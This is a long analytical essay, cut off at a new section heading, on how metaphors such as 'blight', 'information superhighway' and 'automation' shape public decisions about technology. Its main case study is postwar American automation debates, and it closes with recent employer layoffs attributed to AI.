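# How Metaphors for Technology Shape Public Decisions About It: Cases from AI and Automation

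## How the words for a technology can settle part of the argument about it

A metaphor describes one thing in terms that belong to another. Much of the vocabulary of computing is metaphorical, though most of it is so common that few people notice. People say that files sit in folders on a desktop, data flow into a cloud, programs catch viruses, and machines learn. Engineers, advertisers and journalists took these words from offices, weather, medicine and schools because new machines needed names and the words were already familiar. Some have since entered statutes, court rulings, budgets and safety rules.

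Scholars of science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape one another, argue that choosing a word for a technology is already part of the decision about it. People who call a machine "intelligent" or "autonomous", or call its development a "race", bring in assumptions from the word's usual context. Some of these assumptions concern what the technology is for, who bears its risks and what sort of rule would suit it. Firms, users, workers, regulators, courts and the public have to settle these questions among themselves, through what can be called "social negotiation". If they adopt the assumptions along with the word, they may never negotiate the questions at all.

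People describe an unfamiliar technology by comparing it to something they know, and they then expect it to share some of that thing's properties. Some of these expectations concern what should be done about the technology. Once all sides use the same word, nobody has to defend the expectations that come with it. People can still propose a policy that does not fit the word, but they must first argue against the word itself, while everyone else is choosing among the policies that do fit.

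It is easy to show from documents that people describe new things in terms of old ones and draw inferences from the comparison. It is much harder to show that those inferences changed a decision, and most of the disagreement about the argument concerns this second claim.

### What follows from a metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people think and act through metaphors as well as speaking in them. In one of their plainest examples, English speakers treat time as money when they talk of spending, saving, wasting or investing it. Money in their society is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so anyone who thinks of time as money also has to think of it as limited and valuable. These conclusions are the metaphor's entailments, meaning what seems to follow about a thing if one takes its metaphor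 seriously. Employers act on them when they pay by the hour. But the match is only ever partial, since there are no time banks and nobody can recover an hour that went into a failed attempt.

Because the transfer is partial, people who rely on a metaphor notice some aspects of a thing and neglect others. People who treat an argument as a battle think about attack and defence, and may forget that their opponent is giving up time to try to reach an understanding. The neglect is harder to spot when the metaphor is an old one. English speakers talk of putting ideas into words and getting them across to a listener, as if sentences were parcels, so they easily assume that a sentence means the same thing whoever says it. But Lakoff and Johnson point out that a call for new sources of energy means one thing to the president of an oil company and another to the president of Friends of the Earth.

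Lakoff and Johnson's political example is President Jimmy Carter's description of the 1970s energy crisis as "the moral equivalent of war". The metaphor implied an enemy, whom cartoonists drew in Arab headdress, and people began to talk about energy in terms of targets, a chain of command and sacrifices by the population. The physicist Amory Lovins instead described a choice between a "hard" path of oil, coal and nuclear power, which needed heavy capital and military protection, and a "soft" path of sun, wind and other renewable sources, which needed neither. Carter's metaphor left the prevailing idea of energy unquestioned and only how to get enough of it open to debate, while Lovins's raised the question of what kind of energy system to have. Lakoff and Johnson thought the contest was unequal because Carter had more power, and they write, crediting a remark by Charlotte Linde, that people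 in power get to impose their metaphors.

That remark complicates their own case a little, since a president who can impose a metaphor can often impose a policy too. Their evidence, as they acknowledge, consists largely of linguistic examples. It shows that Carter's language fitted a certain approach to energy, but not that a president who had spoken of thrift or good housekeeping would have asked Congress for anything different. Psychologists only later began to test in the laboratory whether changing a metaphor changes what people recommend.

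### How a metaphor sets a problem

Donald Schön of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought a similar idea to public policy. His essay *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993; first published in 1979) treats metaphor as carrying a whole way of seeing from one domain of experience to another. A generative metaphor, in his sense, defines the problem and so suggests its solution. Schön objected to treating social policy as problem solving, in which experts look for the best means to an agreed end. Someone first has to say what is wrong, and he thought the real difficulties lay in that step.

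Schön's example is city housing. In one story, a run-down district suffers from "blight", a disease that will spread unless the affected part is cut out, which in a city means demolition. In the other, the same district is a natural community threatened by the disruption planners propose, so the right policy protects or restores it. Both stories can be true, since the buildings may be rotten and the neighbours close. The two camps disagree about which of these facts is the problem and which is background, and each finds its own answer obvious. Schön took that sense of obviousness as the mark of a generative metaphor.

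This is a case of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and others recede. According to the Encyclopedia of World Problems' *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, Schön held that facts cannot resolve a conflict between frames, because each side has already selected the facts it counts as relevant. That is probably too strong. A city can find out where the tenants of a demolished street went and whether they live better there, and the findings ought to matter to people on both sides. Schön thought people could move beyond their frames. He advised them to spell the metaphor out, list how a slum does and does not resemble a disease, and then look for a description that takes in features from both accounts. He illustrated the last step with a squatter settlement in a developing country. He argued that officials already think in metaphors and would analyse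 policy more rigorously if they noticed.

### When a technology is still open to description

Sociologists of technology give a reason to expect words to matter more when a technology is new. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed treating machines, like scientific facts, as social constructions, and their terms have become standard. During a period of interpretive flexibility, different groups still see a new technology as different things with different problems. This period ends in closure, when one understanding becomes accepted and the alternatives drop out.

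The bicycle is the usual example. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups who gave the high-wheeled model of the 1870s a meaning: its producers, the athletic young men who rode it, women cyclists, and people who opposed cycling. According to *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'*, the social construction approach holds that there are as many artefacts as there are interpretations. Even if that is too strong, people have to decide what would count as an improvement before they can improve a machine, and these groups did not agree.

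Closure can happen without anyone solving the original problem. A manufacturer may simply advertise that the problem is gone, or the problem may change. UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, uses the air tyre as an example of the second. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it because it was ugly and awkward to engineer. Sporting cyclists cared about speed, not vibration. The tyre turned out to be faster, so it won acceptance as the answer to a problem Dunlop had not set out to solve. By about 1898 riders took the whole design for granted. The story supports the idea that redescription matters, but it also shows a limit, because calling the tyre a device for speed would not have persuaded racers if it had been slow.

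Countries can differ in this way over long periods. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea and introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for what they found. The governing idea in the United States was "containment", and the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control. In South Korea, the governing idea was "atoms for development". The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the growth of anti-nuclear movements.

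Sheila Jasanoff later redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect advances in science and technology to bring. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) explain in *Shaping the future* that the new wording extended the idea from nations to corporations, social movements and professional bodies. Their review covers 306 articles in 150 journals. Energy is the most common subject, and another cluster of articles covers data, digitalisation and AI.

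An imaginary is broader than a metaphor. It is a vision of the future backed by institutions, and people pass it on in short phrases such as "atoms for development." The Korean and American comparison holds the technology constant, so reactor physics cannot explain the difference. But the two countries also differed in wealth, domestic fuel and form of government, any of which might account for a good part of what their governments did.

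### The Internet in the pages of *Wired*

Around 2000, commercial and non-commercial users of the Internet were at odds, and nobody had settled how payment, privacy or domain names should work. Wyatt (2004), in *Danger! Metaphors at Work in Economics, Geophysiology, and the Internet*, treated people's metaphors for the Internet as evidence of what they wanted it to become. She argued that people who pictured it as a shopping mall would put their resources into secure payment. People who pictured broadcasting assumed a more passive audience than those who pictured a role-playing game. Hackers favoured images of transparency and puzzle-solving, while computer security experts favoured images of threat.

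Wyatt's clearest link between a phrase and a policy is the "information superhighway." Vice President Al Gore's metaphor guided a range of plans for a national information infrastructure during the first Clinton administration. It resembled a comparison of computing with electricity and transport that was common in the 1970s. That comparison had helped engineers build fast, reliable networks and had also encouraged the kind of regulation then usual for natural monopolies. Virginia Postrel attacked this family of engineering images in the January 1998 issue of *Wired*, a popular magazine for Internet enthusiasts. She objected that highways and bridges imply public money, teams of experts and a future planned from one point to the next. People who shared her outlook preferred organic images of unpredictable growth. Her article shows that at least some people noticed what the metaphor implied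 and disputed it publicly. The phrase outlasted the plans, and Wyatt judges the metaphor to have been far more successful than the policies.

Wyatt studied the fifth-anniversary issue of *Wired*, from January 1998, and the January 2002 issue, published after shares in Internet companies had collapsed. She found six overlapping themes: revolution, evolution, salvation, progress, universalism and the "American dream". In 1998 the editor recalled that the founders had dreamed of global transformation. One contributor rewrote the opening of the Gospel of John with computer code in place of the word, and another promised marketers their Holy Grail. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reported on a journey through Africa with two laptops and fifteen pounds of solar panels. He expected the continent to move directly from farming to an information economy. He acknowledged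 that there would probably be data sweatshops, but said they would pass, as New York's sweatshops had.

Wyatt criticizes such language for what it leaves out. Saying that the Internet evolves implies that no one in particular decides where it goes. If every society is assumed to move along one line of development, people without a connection seem merely late, and the questions of whether they want what is coming and who will profit from it don't arise. She also found a contradiction in the writers' equal fondness for organic and market metaphors. The market of neoclassical economics is modeled on the physics of equilibrium and tends toward rest, which is the opposite of growth.

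Between the two issues, the NASDAQ share index fell from over 5,000 in the spring of 2000 towards its summer 2002 level of about 1,300. Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue*, had also bought the magazine. The magazine's language hardly changed. The 2002 issue gave forty pages to the history of technology, including mock covers for past ages (one announced the wheel), but it described the Internet as one more in a long series of revolutions and still presented markets as more trustworthy than official standards bodies. An article about wireless networks for Native American reservations, and the hope of using them to challenge federal control of the airwaves, was titled "Broadband Cowboy".

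This is good evidence that a group can keep its metaphors through a severe shock, but weak evidence of anything more. Wyatt read two issues of a single magazine with well-known libertarian politics and did not count how often each theme occurred. She may have found that the metaphors persisted, or simply that the magazine's politics did.

Wyatt's comparisons from outside computing are in some ways more telling. Neoclassical economists took the idea of equilibrium from physics and kept it after physicists had largely moved on. Wyatt suggests they kept it partly because it suits the existing order, partly because it describes large inert systems well, and partly because they had come to judge real markets against perfect competition. The chemist James Lovelock, by contrast, gave up a useful metaphor. He had named his theory that the Earth is a single self-regulating system "Gaia", and he used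 the name in lectures to make himself understood. But it shocked other scientists, who discussed the word more than the theory. New Age environmentalists adopted it, and politicians and industrialists used it as an excuse to do little about pollution, since the Earth would supposedly regulate itself. Lovelock and his colleagues switched to "geophysiology", which he believed had helped to unite scientists, although Wyatt notes that physiology is itself a word for the life of animals and plants.

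The Gaia episode comes closer than anything in *Wired* to isolating the effect of a word, because the name changed while the theory stayed roughly the same. However, the evidence is one man's account of how his own work was received, and the theory was also gaining acceptance as normal science in those years.

Wyatt returned to the subject in *Metaphors in critical Internet and digital media studies* (2021). By then, "cloud" computing and the "flow" of data had joined the earlier metaphors of the frontier, the highway and the library. In *Entangled Networks*, Oldfield makes the usual complaint that terms such as "cloud", "desktop" and "frontier" conceal the materials, ecological conditions and labour on which digital systems depend. Wyatt asks scholars to go beyond criticising such terms and supply new metaphors of their own. The proposal assumes that a better word would change something,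 which is the point in dispute.

### Five stages at which a word might matter

A word could affect a technology long before or long after any legislature hears of it. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from "black box" to "the new electricity", and distinguishes five stages at which metaphors for a technology can have consequences.

| Stage | What a metaphor can affect | An example from Maas |
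|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Which ideas attract engineers and money | Talk of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to sustain support after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
| Study of impacts | Which disciplines take up the technology, and with what tools | The analogy between software code and legal text drew legal scholars into the study of code's social effects |
| Regulatory agenda | Whether officials and the public attend to an issue | Stress on visceral injuries strengthened the campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines |
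| Policymaking | Which problems and remedies come to the fore | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates on nanotechnology |
| Legislation and courts | Which existing law applies | American courts in the mid-2000s tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials in censorship cases |

Maas's longest history concerns the innovation stage. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines. The state still prized computers and kept building them. But Soviet scientists came to regard them as tools to think with, while Americans spoke of thinking machines, and much Soviet research went into managing large, complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did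 not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the American defence research agency DARPA was some years into a billion-dollar programme to build machines that think. The contrast suggests that the choice of words influenced research, but a state that bans a metaphor on ideological grounds usually has other ways to direct research, and the history does not separate the effect of the word from that of the ban.

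The effect is easier to trace in policymaking, because a metaphor can lead officials to existing rules. Officials who regard an AI system as a "product" can turn to product-safety law. That law deals with goods on the market, so it does little about dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system. It is also poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights that are not injuries to a consumer.

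The mechanism is most concrete in court, where a judge applying an old statute to a new technology must decide what the technology is like. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot resembles a search engine, its maker might claim some of that protection. If the chatbot's output is novel enough to make it an "information content provider" under the act, the maker is responsible for what it produces, and a business whose product sometimes invents facts becomes much less profitable. Lawyers know this, and litigation over new technology often turns into what Maas calls a battle of analogies. Judges like analogies partly because they spare the court from reopening the purposes of the law.

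### Two complaints about metaphors

Critics of a metaphor may be making either of two complaints, and they often shift between them. One is the accuracy claim, that the metaphor misleads people because it describes the technology inaccurately. In lawsuits against the makers of image generators, plaintiffs have described the systems as sophisticated collage tools that hold compressed copies of the pictures used to train them. Opponents reply that the models store no such copies. People who understand how the models work can investigate whether they do. Much criticism of words such as "learning" and "intelligence" also makes the accuracy claim.

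The selection claim is that even an apt metaphor steers debate by emphasizing some things and leaving out others. Commentators often call data the new oil. This describes their commercial value fairly well, since companies trade data, states compete for them, and fortunes depend on them. But oil belongs to whoever extracts it, and nobody needs to ask about its history before then. People who think of data as oil therefore have little reason to ask whether a company wrongly took them from someone. Maas discusses three other comparisons, each of which is also partly accurate. Those who compare data to sunlight want everyone to share them and worry less about privacy. Those who call data a public utility want public investment and trustworthy stewards. Those who call data labour want the people who generate them to have ownership rights.

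If a metaphor implies something false, the implication can be corrected, and the trouble should stop once people accept the correction. The oil metaphor contains no error to correct, so the remedy is to put another description beside it. Maas leans towards the view that metaphors select when he writes that a metaphor cannot in a sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Yet he also warns of analogies that ascribe to a technology characteristics it does not have, which is surely a way of being wrong. Lakoff and Johnson held that the inferences people draw from a metaphor and the actions they justify with it usually matter more than whether it is true. They also observed that literal descriptions select too. A host who announces that a renowned cellist is coming to dinner may be telling the truth and still leave out that she is a Marxist. If every description selects, selection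 alone is no objection to metaphors. The objection holds only where someone can name what a particular word left out and show that the omission had consequences.

### The objection from interests

Carter's power and the politics of *Wired* both suggest a simpler explanation, that groups choose metaphors to suit interests they already have. An administration that wants to fund a network calls it a highway, while a libertarian magazine that wants the government to stay out uses metaphors about organisms. On this explanation, the metaphor matches the policy because the same interest produced both, and anyone who knew the interest could have predicted the policy without hearing the metaphor.

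Wyatt says outright that social groups use metaphors to promote their interests, and the literature on metaphor offers plenty of examples. Maas notes that social media platforms prefer to be called "technology companies" rather than "media companies". They have reason to, since the name can help determine which rules apply to them. For over a decade, the American armed forces described cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This description supported a larger military role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command, both of which a military would be expected to want. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, made a related argument that sociologists of technology in general should draw on organisational sociology and political economy to take account of the structures within which groups interpret technology.

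Defenders of the argument can grant that interests drive the choice of words and still hold that the words have effects of their own. An interested party already knows what it wants, so it chooses its words for other people, including judges, legislators and voters who have no settled view and little time to form one. If a word leads those people to a conclusion they would not otherwise have reached, it has had an effect, whatever the motive behind it. Interests also depend partly on how people understand their situation. A tenant in one of Schön's districts may want the demolition or dread it, depending on which story about the street the tenant believes. Finally, a group's interests can explain why it chose a word, but they can hardly explain consequences it did not want, as when polluters took up "Gaia" and the word worked against the people who had introduced it.

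When two sides fight over a word, it shows that both believe the word has power. Both may be mistaken, just as people spend money on many things that do not work. This weakens another common reply, that nobody would fight so hard over words if words made no difference.

Both explanations predict that words and policies will match, so a match is not evidence for either. If a term changes while the parties and their interests stay the same, and the options under discussion change too, the term probably had some influence. Experimenters can test for this influence by randomly assigning different wordings to people, though they measure opinions rather than statutes. Records can also provide evidence of it, for example if a drafting committee dropped a proposal for the stated reason that it did not fit the term, or if a company was held to an implication of its own slogan. Interests are probably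 explanation enough if officials settled on a policy before anyone coined the phrase, or if countries with different words and similar interests adopted the same rule. Interests may also set the general direction of a policy while the word affects something narrower, such as which agency runs it or which existing law applies.

### Four questions for any case

Maas ends his review with questions for people about to use a metaphor, such as what other metaphors are available and which features the chosen one obscures. Finding out whether a word affected a past decision requires somewhat different questions.

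1. **Who chose the word, and over what alternatives?** A term that beat a live rival tells more than one that nobody contested, and the identity of the chooser shows which interests the word might have served.
2. **What follows from it?** The entailments that count are those that people in the dispute actually drew. An ingenious reader can derive almost anything from a metaphor afterwards.
3. **Which risks, uses or rules entered or left the discussion?** This asks for particular items, such as a clause, a safety requirement or a class of affected people, that appear in the record under one description and are missing under another.
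4. **Would the outcome probably have been the same without it?** Nobody can run the history again, so the answer can only be a judgement of likelihood. It rests on the order of events, on what happened where people used a different word, and on how strongly the parties with power already wanted the result they got.

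## "Automation": one word for many changes in postwar American factories

Delmar Harder, Ford Motor Company's vice president of manufacturing, usually gets the credit for the word "automation". It entered the language at a conference of Ford engineers in 1946, according to TIME's *The Economy*. In April 1947 Harder set up an Automation Department and gave its engineers the narrow job of finding cheap, reliable ways to move parts from one operation to the next. Infostory's *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (2013), quoting a history of Ford's Cleveland engine plant, reports that each device had to cost less than $3,000, about 10 to 15 percent more than a car worker's annual earnings, and pay for itself within a year. A device near that limit therefore had to save Ford slightly more than one worker's annual wages, or bring in as much through extra output.

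"Automation" comes from "automatic", which describes things that work by themselves. That description is close to literal for a device that passes engine blocks along a line, so "automation" is much less metaphorical than "blight" or "highway". Its critics mostly make the selection claim, that the word draws attention to the machine and away from the manager who bought it, decided where to put it and set its speed.

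### How far the word stretched

Smithsonian Magazine's *Walt Disney Visited a Ford Factory in 1948* credits the word's wider spread to the businessman John Diebold and his book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952). Diebold was thinking of whole factories, which he did not regard as entirely new. *Automated manufacturing planning* notes that he cited a flour mill Oliver Evans built near Philadelphia in 1784, which ran as one continuous process.

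In October 1955 a congressional subcommittee held the first federal hearings on automation. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the report on those hearings, concedes that the word "means widely varying things to different people". One witness, a close associate of the man usually credited with coining the word, used it in Ford's sense, the automatic handling of parts between one process and the next. The subcommittee thought the essential element might be feedback, in which electronic sensors pass information back to an earlier part of a machine so that it can correct for a worn tool. (Such a machine is automatic but not autonomous, since engineers decide in advance what counts as a correct part.) But the members chose to apply the term to all new automatic and electronic processes, along with "improved know-how generally". That definition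 covered printed circuits, office computers and nearly anything else a firm did to get more output from its plant.

The report also links automation to the cotton industry's move out of the northern states, saying it made the northern mills obsolete sooner. Mill owners had been moving south for decades, to a region with lower wages and few unions, but the subcommittee mentions neither the wages nor the unions. Even at Ford, the word "automation" could overstate how new the technology was. RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth* (2022) argues that Harder's own proposals relied mainly on nineteenth-century technology for speeding up the production line.

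This is the reverse of interpretive flexibility, because the groups used one word for different machines, and sometimes when there was no new machine.

### Resnikoff's argument

The labour historian Jason Resnikoff thinks this looseness was useful to employers. His *Labor's End* (2022) treats automation as an ideology instead of a technology. Postwar managers ran lines faster, gave each worker more to do, or moved production elsewhere. Calling the results automation made these decisions look like a stage of industrial progress that no one in particular had chosen and no one could sensibly oppose. In University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he adds that the changes employers called automation often did not reduce the human labour a job required.

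Resnikoff argues that the unions and their allies also believed the story, as firmly as anyone. They thought automation would end manual labour in industry, and many of them welcomed this because they saw freedom as something people enjoy away from work. Someone who expects a job to vanish has little reason to fight over the pace of work and more reason to bargain over what comes afterwards, such as layoff pay, retraining and shorter hours. In his doctoral dissertation, Resnikoff extends the claim to government, arguing that ideas about automation influenced the welfare programmes of President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society.

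If he is right, records from the period should show that unions and officials dealt at length with the consequences of new machinery but seldom with who decided to install it or how people worked with it.

### The 1955 hearings

The subcommittee sat for nine days and heard more than twenty witnesses. According to the catalogue record of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, it noted in its opening statement that popular magazines were asking whether automation was a "blessing" or a "curse", words that both present automation as something that happens to people.

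Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations and of the car workers' union, was one of the witnesses. He had warned the full Joint Committee about automation earlier in 1955. He described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, and he foresaw whole plants and offices under electronic control. TIME's *AUTOMATION* reports that he urged the Administration to start planning before the country drifted into mass unemployment. OPEIU's *Automation Can Be Expected to Displace Many Office Workers, Coughlin Testifies* (1955) reports that Howard Coughlin of the office workers' union told the October hearings that single electronic machines had already displaced scores of clerks, though he too expected long-term benefits.

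Ralph Cordiner, the president of General Electric, told the subcommittee that only the term "automation" was new. The digest of his testimony that General Electric (1955) printed for its office staff describes automation as "a natural evolutionary step" in the use of science to get the world's work done. He predicted a shortage of workers over the coming decade and asked for tax policies that would encourage companies to invest.

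The subcommittee reported with satisfaction that no witness had opposed automation. It wanted employers to count the costs of displacing and retraining workers against the savings from new machinery. It also called for a better public employment service, especially for middle-aged workers, and for more technical education, partly because the Soviet Union was training engineers faster. It saw no need for broad new legislation, and it warned unions against "a blind defense of the status quo".

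This closely fits Resnikoff's argument, but some of the testimony fits it less well. Cordiner spoke openly about managers' decisions and evidently thought they did him credit. He explained how a businessman weighs each investment, and how General Electric planned its changes so that workers whose jobs had gone could fill the places of people who quit, retired or died. The company had hired about 40,000 people in the previous twelve months to replace those who had left.

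Reuther also talked of a revolution more than the employers did. The day after Reuther appeared before the full committee, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, complained at a Chamber of Commerce meeting in Pennsylvania that automation had become "a menacing word" used to frighten the public. Fairless evidently did not think the word served employers. Resnikoff could fairly answer that the two men agreed on the more important point, that the machines were coming, and disagreed only about whether to welcome them.

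### What the car workers asked for and what they got

By the time of the October hearings, Reuther's own union had already bargained with automation in mind. The United Automobile Worker's *A Program on Which to Build Our Future* (1954) records that 1,100 delegates met in Detroit in November 1954 and adopted a list of demands headed by a guaranteed annual employment plan. Only three voted against the union board's report on automation and the shorter working week. Oliver's *Guaranteed Wage Big Issue In America* describes the proposal the union took to Ford and General Motors. Workers would get 40 hours of work or pay every week unless the company had told them in advance that they would be laid off for the whole week. Those with two years' service would have further protection.

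In June 1955 Ford agreed to a smaller plan, under which it paid five cents into a trust fund for each hour its employees worked. Workers who lost their jobs could draw on the fund to bring their state unemployment benefit up to 65 percent of take-home pay for four weeks and 60 percent for up to 22 weeks more. Reuther called the contract "one of the most historic agreements" the union had written. Marquart quotes the remark in *The "Guaranteed Annual Wage"*, an article on the contract's limits.

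The original demand would have constrained management more than it appears to, because an employer who has to pay for idle weeks has a reason to keep production steady and bring in machines gradually. The settlement removed most of that pressure and left only compensation. Ford paid five cents per hour worked, so a layoff cost the company little extra. Other union leaders were asking for much the same. George Meany, who led the newly merged AFL-CIO, promised in 1956 that labour would not resist industrial progress, and *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour* reports that he wanted retraining and layoff pay to soften its effects.

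Not every union bargained this way. *Taming the Machine* (Watson, 2023) compares the car workers with longshore workers on the Pacific coast, whose union had won considerable control over hiring and the size of work gangs. In 1960 that union agreed to let employers change the rules and bring in machinery largely as they wished. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The word "automation" was as familiar on the docks as in Detroit, but on the docks the two sides negotiated over control of the work. The longshore workers had much more control to bargain with than the car workers did.

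Congress came back to the subject in the early 1960s, after unemployment had stayed above 5 percent for several years. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a hearing that July on proposals for a national commission, and Congress soon created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and the economist Robert Solow.

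The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed unemployment mostly on weak demand. It concluded that machines eliminated particular jobs but not work in general. It recommended public employment for people who could find no other work, a minimum income for families, and more years of free schooling. These proposals were much bolder than those of 1955, and nearly all concerned what happens to people after their jobs are gone. The commission also urged employers to fit jobs better to the people doing them, but it did not propose a new right for workers to have a say over machinery.

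The record therefore supports Resnikoff on the remedies. It gives less support to the idea that the word dictated what people believed, since a commission with "automation" in its name examined the popular inference that the end of work was near and rejected it.

### Machines that did replace people

The plainest reading of the period is that machines replaced labour in familiar trades and people needed a word for it. In Reuther's example, 41 workers had replaced 117, a real reduction whatever the change was called. The subcommittee heard that diesel engines were partly responsible for persistent unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania, a railway town. At General Electric's plant in Evendale, Ohio, about 30 young women were doing calculations by hand in 1952, when the company installed an IBM computer. Three years later, about 20 women did this work. Another 40 women worked as programmers,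 at higher pay, and some 50 men analysed problems and covered the night shifts. The company presented this as evidence that computers create employment. The department did employ more people, though the computer had also taken over much of the work the original 30 women were hired to do.

Fairless made a similar argument about telephone operators, whose numbers rose by 79 percent between 1940 and 1950 while dial telephones were spreading. This was a fair point in 1955, but the occupation has since almost disappeared.

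Not everyone who believed in automation learned of it from management. James Boggs, a Black car worker in Detroit and a radical writer, predicted in the early 1960s that America was heading for "full unemployment". He had no wish to help his employer, and he could see the shop floor for himself. Resnikoff would count him among the allies of labour who accepted the employers' story, but it seems unwise to treat his testimony only as evidence of the employers' influence.

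The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The fall from 117 workers to 41 shows that the line needed fewer people, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining 41 worked, which is what Resnikoff wants to ask. Answering both questions would have required records of staffing and workload before and after each change. The subcommittee had no such figures, and it recommended better statistics on productivity and on shifts between occupations. Because "automation" covered both a machine that took over a task and a manager who got more work out of the remaining staff, people could easily mistake evidence of the first for a justification of the second.

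### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In the interview *Whence Automation* (Lichtenstein, 2024), the historian Nelson Lichtenstein asked Resnikoff and his co-author Salem Elzway how well the argument applies in other settings. Resnikoff applies it to artificial intelligence in Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024), where he writes that employers use the term AI to present technological progress, the breaking of unions and the degrading of work as the same thing.

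Employers use the term "AI" to explain job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, the most for that month since 2022. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers attributed 28 percent of these cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that AI accounted for 20,992 cuts in November, more than sixteen times October's number, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month figure was 21 percent of all cuts announced in that period and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

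Meanwhile, total announced cuts for all causes fell by 41 percent, to 692,510. More than half of the decline came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally heavy in 2025. Private employers also announced fewer cuts, but they attributed a growing share of them to AI.

These are counts of stated reasons, and nobody has a reliable figure for how often the stated reason is the real one. The sixteenfold rise in a month reflects a few large employers making announcements at about the same time, some about the distant future. It can hardly reflect a sixteenfold change in what the technology does. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and nobody can yet observe whether machines will do that work.

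Wider evidence suggests that more layoffs are attributed to AI than it has caused. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs saw no AI-driven wave of layoffs so far, though they expected displacement to grow after 2027. Unemployment stood at 4.1 percent in October. However, CFi.CN mentions research finding that layoffs are relatively common at large companies that have adopted AI, and that people early in their careers are worse affected. National averages would not show this pattern clearly, and they can't establish what happened at any one firm.

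Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) offers a more useful test. It relays advice from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that a company's plan should name the work AI changes. An outsider could then later check whether a machine was doing that work, or whether the company had dropped it, sent it abroad or given it to the remaining staff.

Employers have a reason to be vague about why they cut jobs. Attributing the cuts to AI lets a company present itself to investors as modern and efficient instead of admitting that sales are poor. The explanation also affects what everyone else asks for. If AI has removed the jobs, retraining and income support look like the natural response, as they did in 1955, but if the remaining staff are doing the work of those who left, a union would do better to bargain over workloads. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced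 labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that people too often bring up AI as a distraction from employers' greater bargaining power. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes giving workers influence over whether and how their firm adopts AI, as well as help in adapting to it. Resnikoff asks, in the headline of an interview by Checa (2025), *Jason Resnikoff, US labour historian*, who will deal with technological change if unions do not negotiate over it and the state does not regulate it.

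But the public has responded to this talk with less goodwill than in 1955. Fears about jobs, along with worries over electricity and water, have contributed to a campaign against data centres. In 2026, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Employers who attribute layoffs to AI may be helping to turn people against it.

### What the word can answer for

One of the four questions to ask in any case is who chose the word. A Ford executive coined "automation," but that proves little, because unions took up the word as readily as management did and nobody had to impose it. "Mechanization" and "technological change" were also available, and the second appears beside "automation" in the title of the hearings. Another question is what seemed to follow from the word. People at the time drew two conclusions, that the change was a natural development, which Cordiner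 preferred, and that manual work was coming to an end, which Boggs preferred.

Resnikoff's best evidence concerns the third question, about what entered or left the discussion. Retraining, severance pay, schooling, local unemployment and the length of the working week all came up in 1955. But none of the subcommittee's eleven recommendations deals with the pace of work, the number of people assigned to a machine, or a right for workers to be heard before an employer installs one. The pace of work was already a known issue, since car workers had gone on strike over the speed-up in the 1930s.

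It probably would not have been on the list under another name either. In the winter of 1945 to 1946, car workers struck General Motors for 113 days and demanded, among other things, to see the company's books to learn what it could afford. General Motors treated this as an attack on management's right to run the business, and won. That was months before Harder's engineers had the word "automation". In *Adapt or Resist*, Parker (2022) finds that American unions between 1950 and 1975 divided over automation according to how wide a range of occupations they represented. A vocabulary they all shared does not easily explain that division. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled in *Fibreboard* that an employer had to bargain before contracting out its maintenance work. Justice Potter Stewart, writing separately, set the limit that employers wanted but used the older term, saying that the duty did not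 extend to decisions such as investing in "labor-saving machinery".

Employers had thus won most of the argument over control by means other than the word "automation". The word probably did more to reconcile unions to the result, by giving them a future of leisure and security to bargain for. Resnikoff's dissertation ends in the mid-1970s, when rank-and-file militancy and growing distrust of industrial society led unions, managers and lawmakers to call for the "humanization" of work.

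## "Artificial intelligence": choosing and contesting the name of a field

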